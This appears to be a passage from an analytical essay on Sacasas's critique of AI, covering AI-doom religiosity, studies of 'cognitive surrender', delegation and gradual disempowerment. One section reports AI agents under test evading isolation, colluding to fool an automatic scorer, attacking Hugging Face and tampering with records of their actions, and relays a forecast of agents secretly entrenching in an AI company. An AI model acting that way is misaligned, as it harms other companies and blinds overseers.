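Noble's history may explain why engineers find stories about godlike machines easy to believe, but the machines may still be dangerous. Similarly, if a man checks the stove more often than his neighbours do because his father was terrified of fire, his childhood explains the habit but has no bearing on whether the kitchen is on fire.

Some critics who tell this history only point out the resemblance. An essay for the American Social Science Research Council describes the expected AI superintelligence, in a rhetorical question, as "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres treats those who fear doom and those who want acceleration as members of one futuristic faith. That may be a fair description of both groups, but it doesn't settle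 which of them is right about the danger.

Thomas Moynihan finds even more Christian echoes than Sacasas does, and he draws a more careful conclusion. He is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has a stake in the matter. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024), he compares superintelligence with the God of late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who imagined a being of unlimited power and distinguished what God had done from everything God could do. Moynihan likens this to the modern distinction between AI systems that are aligned with human interests and those that are not. Yet he calls the risks "very real" and says the recurrence of old themes should make people vigilant about how they frame the danger.

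He supports this with a dispute between two German thinkers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was only a disguised version of the Christian expectation of the last days, and was therefore illegitimate. Sacasas's list of renamed doctrines resembles Löwith's argument, although he doesn't say outright that the borrowing makes progress false. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that the idea of progress had its own source. The apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and people gradually came to see history as the record of their own discoveries and inventions. Blumenberg thought they only later used the idea of progress to explain where all of history was going, because Christianity no longer did, and that it explained this badly.

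Moynihan thinks something similar may have happened to existential risk. He considers concern about a dangerous technology reasonable, but he sees the belief that a well-behaved superintelligence would settle every human question for good as a theological hope in secular terms. He also distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. In a religious apocalypse, the moral order of the universe finally triumphs, whereas extinction would leave a physical universe with nobody in it to care about right and wrong.

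Noble's history does weaken engineers' beliefs as evidence. If engineers would tend to believe in godlike machines whatever the facts were, their belief counts for less, and so do the survey medians. The history doesn't weaken arguments that others can check or records of what a machine did.

### The case without a disembodied mind

The argument for existential risk requires only a capable system with the wrong aim, not a mind free of matter. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources, so such a system could take what people need without hating them or being conscious. It would also have a physical body of chips, buildings and power lines, and its need for these is part of what would bring it into conflict with people.

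One version of the argument, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues call "gradual disempowerment", comes close to Sacasas's own concerns. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes their suggestion that several social systems could each drift away from human influence until people had lost control of the whole. No single machine would have to rebel for this to happen. The idea would hardly have surprised Ellul, who thought efficiency could push moral and political choice aside in one field after another.

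### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, worked with another group, Redwood Research.

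Some of the agents had exercises that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators concluded that most of the attackers were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the group. OpenAI had not asked the agents to do any of this. Capable systems had worked together toward an unintended goal and harmed another company, as people who argue that AI poses an existential risk warn they might.

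Publicity can't explain the evidence away. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which they analysed with a lot of help from AI tools that METR itself calls "often-unreliable". METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis and limited the dates it covered. OpenAI could also remove confidential material. These conditions are a reason to suspect that something is missing from the report, but not that OpenAI staged an attack on another company to sell software.

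But the incident falls far short of human extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", though some had tampered with records of their own actions. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and nothing they found shows that agents could keep control of a company if people were determined to shut them down.

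Another investigator, METR's Ajeya Cotra, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says the incident feels more than 50 percent of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. The figure is her sense of the distance covered, not a probability. She thinks agents might next establish themselves secretly inside an AI company, recruit more capable models as these appear, and gradually come to control the company's work. She also says the July agents were not trying very hard to "play the long game". Her forecast depends on several steps that nobody has yet observed.

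The agents also don't fit the figure in *Apocalyptic AI* well. Sacasas describes a single detached mind that masters the material world, whereas the investigators found many programs exchanging notes on how to beat a test. If dangerous AI looks like this, the old dream of an immortal intellect may be a poor guide to it, both for people who believe in the dream and for Sacasas, who thinks it explains their fear.

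### An explanation without a probability

Sacasas can answer that he set out to explain why the fear takes the form of a hostile superior mind, and that he never estimated the danger. He told Plough that people outside the industry find it hard to judge "what is actually possible". If he claims only to explain the fear, his account could be true whether the chance of extinction is one in a thousand or one in two, and the break-in at Hugging Face does not refute it.

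However, Sacasas claims more when he says how the threat "must" be understood, because he is telling readers to look past the machine to the history behind it. To justify this, he would have to make an argument about the machines themselves, which his broad use of "AI" leaves out. A disaster could be the culmination of a long historical trajectory and also be caused by a machine that nobody can switch off.

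In another fragment of the same essay, Sacasas quotes an exchange between Arendt and the philosopher Hans Jonas at a 1972 conference. Jonas said that modern enterprises tend to move towards ultimate situations, and that since nobody knows what is ultimately desirable, people should "at least abstain from allowing eschatological situations to come about". Arendt agreed. Jonas's rule does not depend on whether the chance of disaster is 5 percent or 10, and it would give Sacasas a reason to support a halt to superintelligence without settling the argument about machines, though he does not draw that conclusion.

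## What Sacasas thinks AI is doing to people now

Sacasas writes far more about how AI affects people's lives than about whether it might kill them. He thinks AI products, even when they work as intended, are already changing how their users perceive, judge and relate to others. His concern is with formation, the way technology shapes the people who use it, which is also what first drew him to study technology.

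### Why he says AI is not a tool

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Sacasas argues that AI is "an environment, and you are in it", rather than a tool that a person can pick up and put down. An environment changes people's attention and judgement while they are busy with something else. He therefore rejects the advice that people only need to learn to use AI well. He thinks careful use gives little protection, and that confidence in one's own vigilance probably makes things worse.

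He mainly compares AI to the smartphone. He says that nearly 20 years of phones and social media have shown that such products reshape "even the most vigilant and virtuous user". The comparison helps because someone who puts their phone in a drawer will still have friends who arrange the evening in a group chat, and a bank that may send login codes to the phone.

Sacasas also draws on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who compared the content of a medium to the meat a burglar carries to distract the watchdog. On this view, people who argue about whether a chatbot's essay is good may miss how the habit of asking for essays is affecting them.

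Late in life, Illich decided that his earlier work on tools was inadequate, because the age of tools had given way to an age of systems in the mid-twentieth century. As far as Sacasas knows, he never explained the distinction at length. Sacasas takes it to mean that people can remain separate from a tool and control it, but can't do the same with a system. A carpenter decides when to use a hammer, but an office worker with an AI assistant in her email and calendar has to read past its suggestions even if she ignores them, and her colleagues may not ignore theirs.

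Sacasas draws the line between tools and environments too sharply. A reader commenting on The Convivial Society pointed out that a violin also changes its player, by training the fingers, the ear and the sense of rhythm. A better test is whether a person can stop using the technology. Anyone can close a chatbot's window, but Sacasas quotes a New Yorker writer whose sixth-grade daughter sees the prompt "Help me write" whenever she starts an essay on her school laptop, and it comes back after she dismisses it.

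### What two sets of experiments found

Sacasas has little evidence of his own about careful users, and he calls it anecdotal. A reader who works at a company of 600,000 people told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist said over lunch that he could feel his own judgement shifting.

But Sacasas also points to two recent studies that Charley Johnson discusses in *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*. Charley Johnson was answering the AI enthusiast Steven Johnson, who likes to show a model his draft and ask what he is missing.

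In one of the studies in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They were also more confident than the people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

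Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as accepting AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2 percent of the time. Charley Johnson repeats this figure, but it overstates the chatbot's influence because it includes the many people who would have given the same wrong answer, such as 10 cents, without help. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

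The experiment doesn't show that AI makes people's answers worse overall. On these averages, people with the chatbot would do better than people without it if it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. Sacasas could reply that he cares about how AI affects people's judgement, regardless of their scores. However, Shaw and Nave studied a single session and did not measure whether anyone reasoned worse afterwards.

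The other study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, bears more directly on careful users. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and their colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some had an AI assistant that suggested ways to finish their sentences and favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, those people expressed attitudes closer to the assistant's position. Most had not noticed its bias or its influence, and warning them about the bias made no difference.

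Johnson adds that opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. This supports Sacasas's view that a user can be careful and still change without noticing. But the researchers built in the bias deliberately, and a survey taken right after a task can't show whether the change lasts.

### What people lose by delegating

Sacasas (2024) took the title of *Life Cannot Be Delegated* from a line by the historian Lewis Mumford. He uses "life" to mean a full and whole life, which requires a person's own involvement. Drawing on Illich's idea of thresholds, he argues that people can delegate some tasks without harm, but past a certain point they no longer have that kind of life. He won't say where that point is, because it varies from person to person, but he asks people to be especially careful with tasks through which they care for others, develop a skill, make moral judgements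 or take responsibility.

In *what should we be doing for ourselves*, a podcast interview with The Examined Life, Sacasas uses writing as an example. Some writers suggest letting AI produce the first draft and then revising it. Sacasas objects that he often finds out what he thinks by drafting, and sometimes discovers that his argument is weaker than he thought. A writer who lets AI write the draft may get the same thousand words without learning these things.

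People who favour delegation often quote the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking. In *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, Sacasas agrees that this is true of athletes, who repeat drills until they can make the movements without thinking. But an athlete who had a machine do the drills would never learn to play. Whether delegation is harmful therefore depends partly on whether the person needs the skill for something else. Many people can do without long division, but a lawyer who never learns to read contracts closely will have trouble telling whether an AI summary of one is right.

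In the same essay, Sacasas compares AI to the unconscious. He argues that as AI agents take on more tasks, more of what happens in society happens without anyone's active judgement. He also calls the chatbot an "anti-therapist" that soothes people and leads them away from self-knowledge. He suggests that this retreat of consciousness may explain some of the anxiety and aggression in public life, but he gives no evidence for this and admits that the essay is odd.

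In *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas says "the arc of AI bends toward demoralization". He quotes Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University who had spent much of two years talking with professors and students about AI. Faculty had previously told Shirky they were vexed, curious, angry or excited, but many now spoke of sadness for the first time, and he found sadness among students too. Sacasas attributes some of it to people handing over to AI activities that used to give them satisfaction and purpose.

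He also quotes Marc Watkins, who, like Shirky, writes from inside a university and says students can lose their sense of purpose even if they never use AI. They see the advertisements, watch classmates do homework with it, hear their professors discuss it, and wonder what the point of their own work is. This is the best support for calling AI an environment, because avoiding the tool would not help these students. But this is only an observation from someone close to them. In the passages Sacasas quotes, neither Shirky nor Watkins compares these students with similar students elsewhere, and students have other reasons to be sad.

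### The kite

Sacasas answers the demoralised student with the example of the swallow-tailed kite. People have built machines that fly faster and farther than this bird, but nobody thinks it should stop flying, because it doesn't fly to prove that it is unique.

The student seems to reason that writing is worth doing only if people are the best at it, or the only ones who can do it, so a machine that writes better makes her writing pointless. Sacasas rejects that premise. He thinks people should write, reason and make judgements because exercising these abilities makes them happy, and a better machine doesn't change that. People still enjoy playing chess decades after computers overtook the best human players, which supports his view.

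The argument is less convincing when other people depend on the result. A doctor who enjoys reading scans shouldn't insist on doing it alone if a machine misses fewer tumours. The argument also doesn't help someone who needs to be paid. A translator can keep translating for pleasure after her clients switch to software, but she will need another income. Sacasas says that other people can "turn the machine against us" and calls this "a different problem", but for many workers it is the main one.

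A commenter found the essay one-dimensional and argued that people are irreplaceable in deeper ways, through their bodies and experience. Sacasas doesn't need that claim, although he admits in a footnote that saying what makes people happy requires some account of what people are. His argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on finding something machines will never do. People who base their dignity on such a thing may have to keep replacing it as machines improve.

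### Loneliness

In the 2023 Plough interview, Sacasas said that chatbots might "augment, rather than address the problem of loneliness", which he called one of the "non-apocalyptic dangers". He discussed Replika, a company that made companion chatbots, some of them erotic. When legal trouble in Italy led to a sudden shutdown, some users were distressed at losing what they experienced as a relationship. He also recalled that Weizenbaum's secretary asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so that she could talk to the simple chatbot ELIZA.

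Sacasas thinks people want a listener who acknowledges them and doesn't judge them. Friends can listen this way, but they can also be bored, busy or hurt. A chatbot removes most of that risk, and he fears that people who get used to it will turn to machines for what they should get from one another.

The cases he cites show that people can become attached to chatbots, but not that chatbots make people lonelier. A single survey wouldn't settle it either. If it found that people with AI companions were lonelier than others, the chatbots might be the cause. But lonely people might also be more likely to try chatbots, or something else, such as moving to a new town, might have led to both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign some people to use a companion.

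### Training perception

Sacasas thinks media literacy, the usual remedy, isn't enough. It teaches people how a technology works and how to check what it produces, but he thinks the damage is to perception as well as beliefs. He wants people to train their perception through asceticism, a disciplined practice that recovers the use of their senses and judgement. He takes the idea from Illich, who argued in the mid-1990s that when a society becomes a system, people find their senses useless because of the instruments meant to extend them.

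Illich connected this training with friendship. He thought people had to reclaim their senses to give up the kind of technique that hinders friendship. One way to understand this is that a friend has to notice things, such as a forced laugh or a long pause, and people used to managing each other through screens may get worse at noticing them. In *Common Worlds, Common Sense, and the Digital Realm*, Sacasas also quotes a 1996 interview in which Illich tied hope to hospitality, a practice of "threshold, table, patience, listening" that could produce friendship and community.

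Sacasas had this remedy in mind before ChatGPT existed. Chartable lists a May 2021 episode of his podcast that recommends an "askesis of perception" (askesis is Greek for training). He calls the project unfinished, and he has no detailed programme. In The Examined Life he makes modest practical suggestions, such as spending time outdoors, learning the names of plants and animals, and talking to neighbours. He was a little frustrated at first when his young children wanted to help him cook, but he came to see the slower meal as a chance to talk with his daughter and teach her something.

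### Whether discipline can help

A long-time reader commenting on The Convivial Society found a contradiction in Sacasas's position. If technology deforms even the most vigilant users, the reader asked, "what can training do?" Asceticism makes sense only if it changes the outcome. If it means learning what to refuse, when, and for what purpose, it sounds a lot like learning to use AI wisely, which is the advice Sacasas wanted to discard.

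The reader is right about Sacasas's wording, but an environment can affect everyone to different degrees. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. Even so, they got only 45.5 percent of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent on a puzzle they had to solve without it. Payment and feedback reduced the harm but did not remove it, and in ordinary life people rarely find out so quickly that they were wrong.

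People who consulted the chatbot once or never did about as well as people who had no access to it. Because this was their choice, they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, the result fits the idea that abstaining is easier than constantly checking. Sacasas distrusts constant checking for a related reason, citing Pascal's criticism of the Stoics for imagining that people could always do what they could do once.

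In a comment on Sacasas's essay about the unconscious, a former student of Borgmann, the philosopher of technology, suggested that because people have limited willpower, they should use their calmer moments to arrange their surroundings so that good habits are easy. A family might keep phones out of the kitchen, or a writer might draft in a notebook. This kind of asceticism does not require anyone to resist temptation all day, and it is compatible with the claim that environments shape people. But it does require Sacasas to admit that being careful matters, if people do it early enough.

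### Who can afford to refuse

People who control their surroundings can arrange them more easily. A tenured professor can ban AI from a seminar, but a junior employee whose manager counts AI use can't easily avoid it, nor can a student who needs an AI course to graduate. Sacasas knows that power over technology is very unequal. He says in a footnote that saying people are "invited" to delegate is a euphemism, since employers and others sometimes pressure or even coerce them.

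The problem also affects his domestic examples. Borgmann argued that a wood fire gave everyone in a household a part in keeping it warm, whereas central heating requires no work from them. But somebody had to chop the wood in the cold, and many people were glad to stop. In The Examined Life, Sacasas concedes that care work has often been divided by gender, perhaps unjustly. He also says that as a working parent he understands wanting dinner to make itself.

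Sacasas answers that each person's threshold is different, so nobody has to keep a hearth or wash dishes by hand. This keeps his advice from becoming a demand on exhausted people, but it doesn't help someone whose employer pushes her past a threshold she already knows. She needs a union, a law or colleagues who will refuse with her. The interview mentions the Amish, who judge each new technology by the values of their community, so no member has to hold out alone. Most people don't belong to such a community. His advice is therefore good for people with some freedom to act on it, and it shows everyone else what they should bargain for.

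### Whether a catastrophe would make this irrelevant

Boredom, sadness and poor essays are harms happening now, and they matter even if AI might kill everyone later. People still raise children and study music under the threat of nuclear war. If the catastrophe were certain and close, it would be hard to deny that these present harms hardly matter. How to divide money and effort between reducing them and preventing the catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which Sacasas doesn't estimate.

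The two concerns also overlap. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues, explains why people might lose influence over social systems. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition puts any company or country that holds back at a disadvantage. A loss of influence in one area can also spread to others, for instance when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law. The paper counts a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe.

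Sacasas would recognise the process, in which each act of delegation is convenient but together they are disastrous. In his essay on the unconscious, he approvingly quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who says that in our familiar fear of superintelligence we may miss the subtler danger that AI moves the processes of civilisation out from under conscious supervision. The experiments on cognitive surrender are also relevant, because people who stop checking AI's answers are poorly placed to notice institutions drifting away from them.

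But Kulveit and his colleagues care mainly about who has influence, whereas Sacasas cares mainly about what kind of people we become. Citizens who cook, write, make music and look after one another, but have no power over an economy that machines run, would have much of what Sacasas values. Kulveit and his colleagues would still consider their position a disaster if they could never change it. Citizens who keep every vote and veto but ask a chatbot how to use them would formally remain in control, but Sacasas would say they have delegated their lives.

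The remedies also differ. Kulveit and his colleagues want to measure how much influence people still have, strengthen it, and limit AI's influence. A family that puts its phones away at dinner does almost nothing to change the incentives of companies and states. But laws that protect human influence will achieve little if people no longer want to make decisions or no longer know how.
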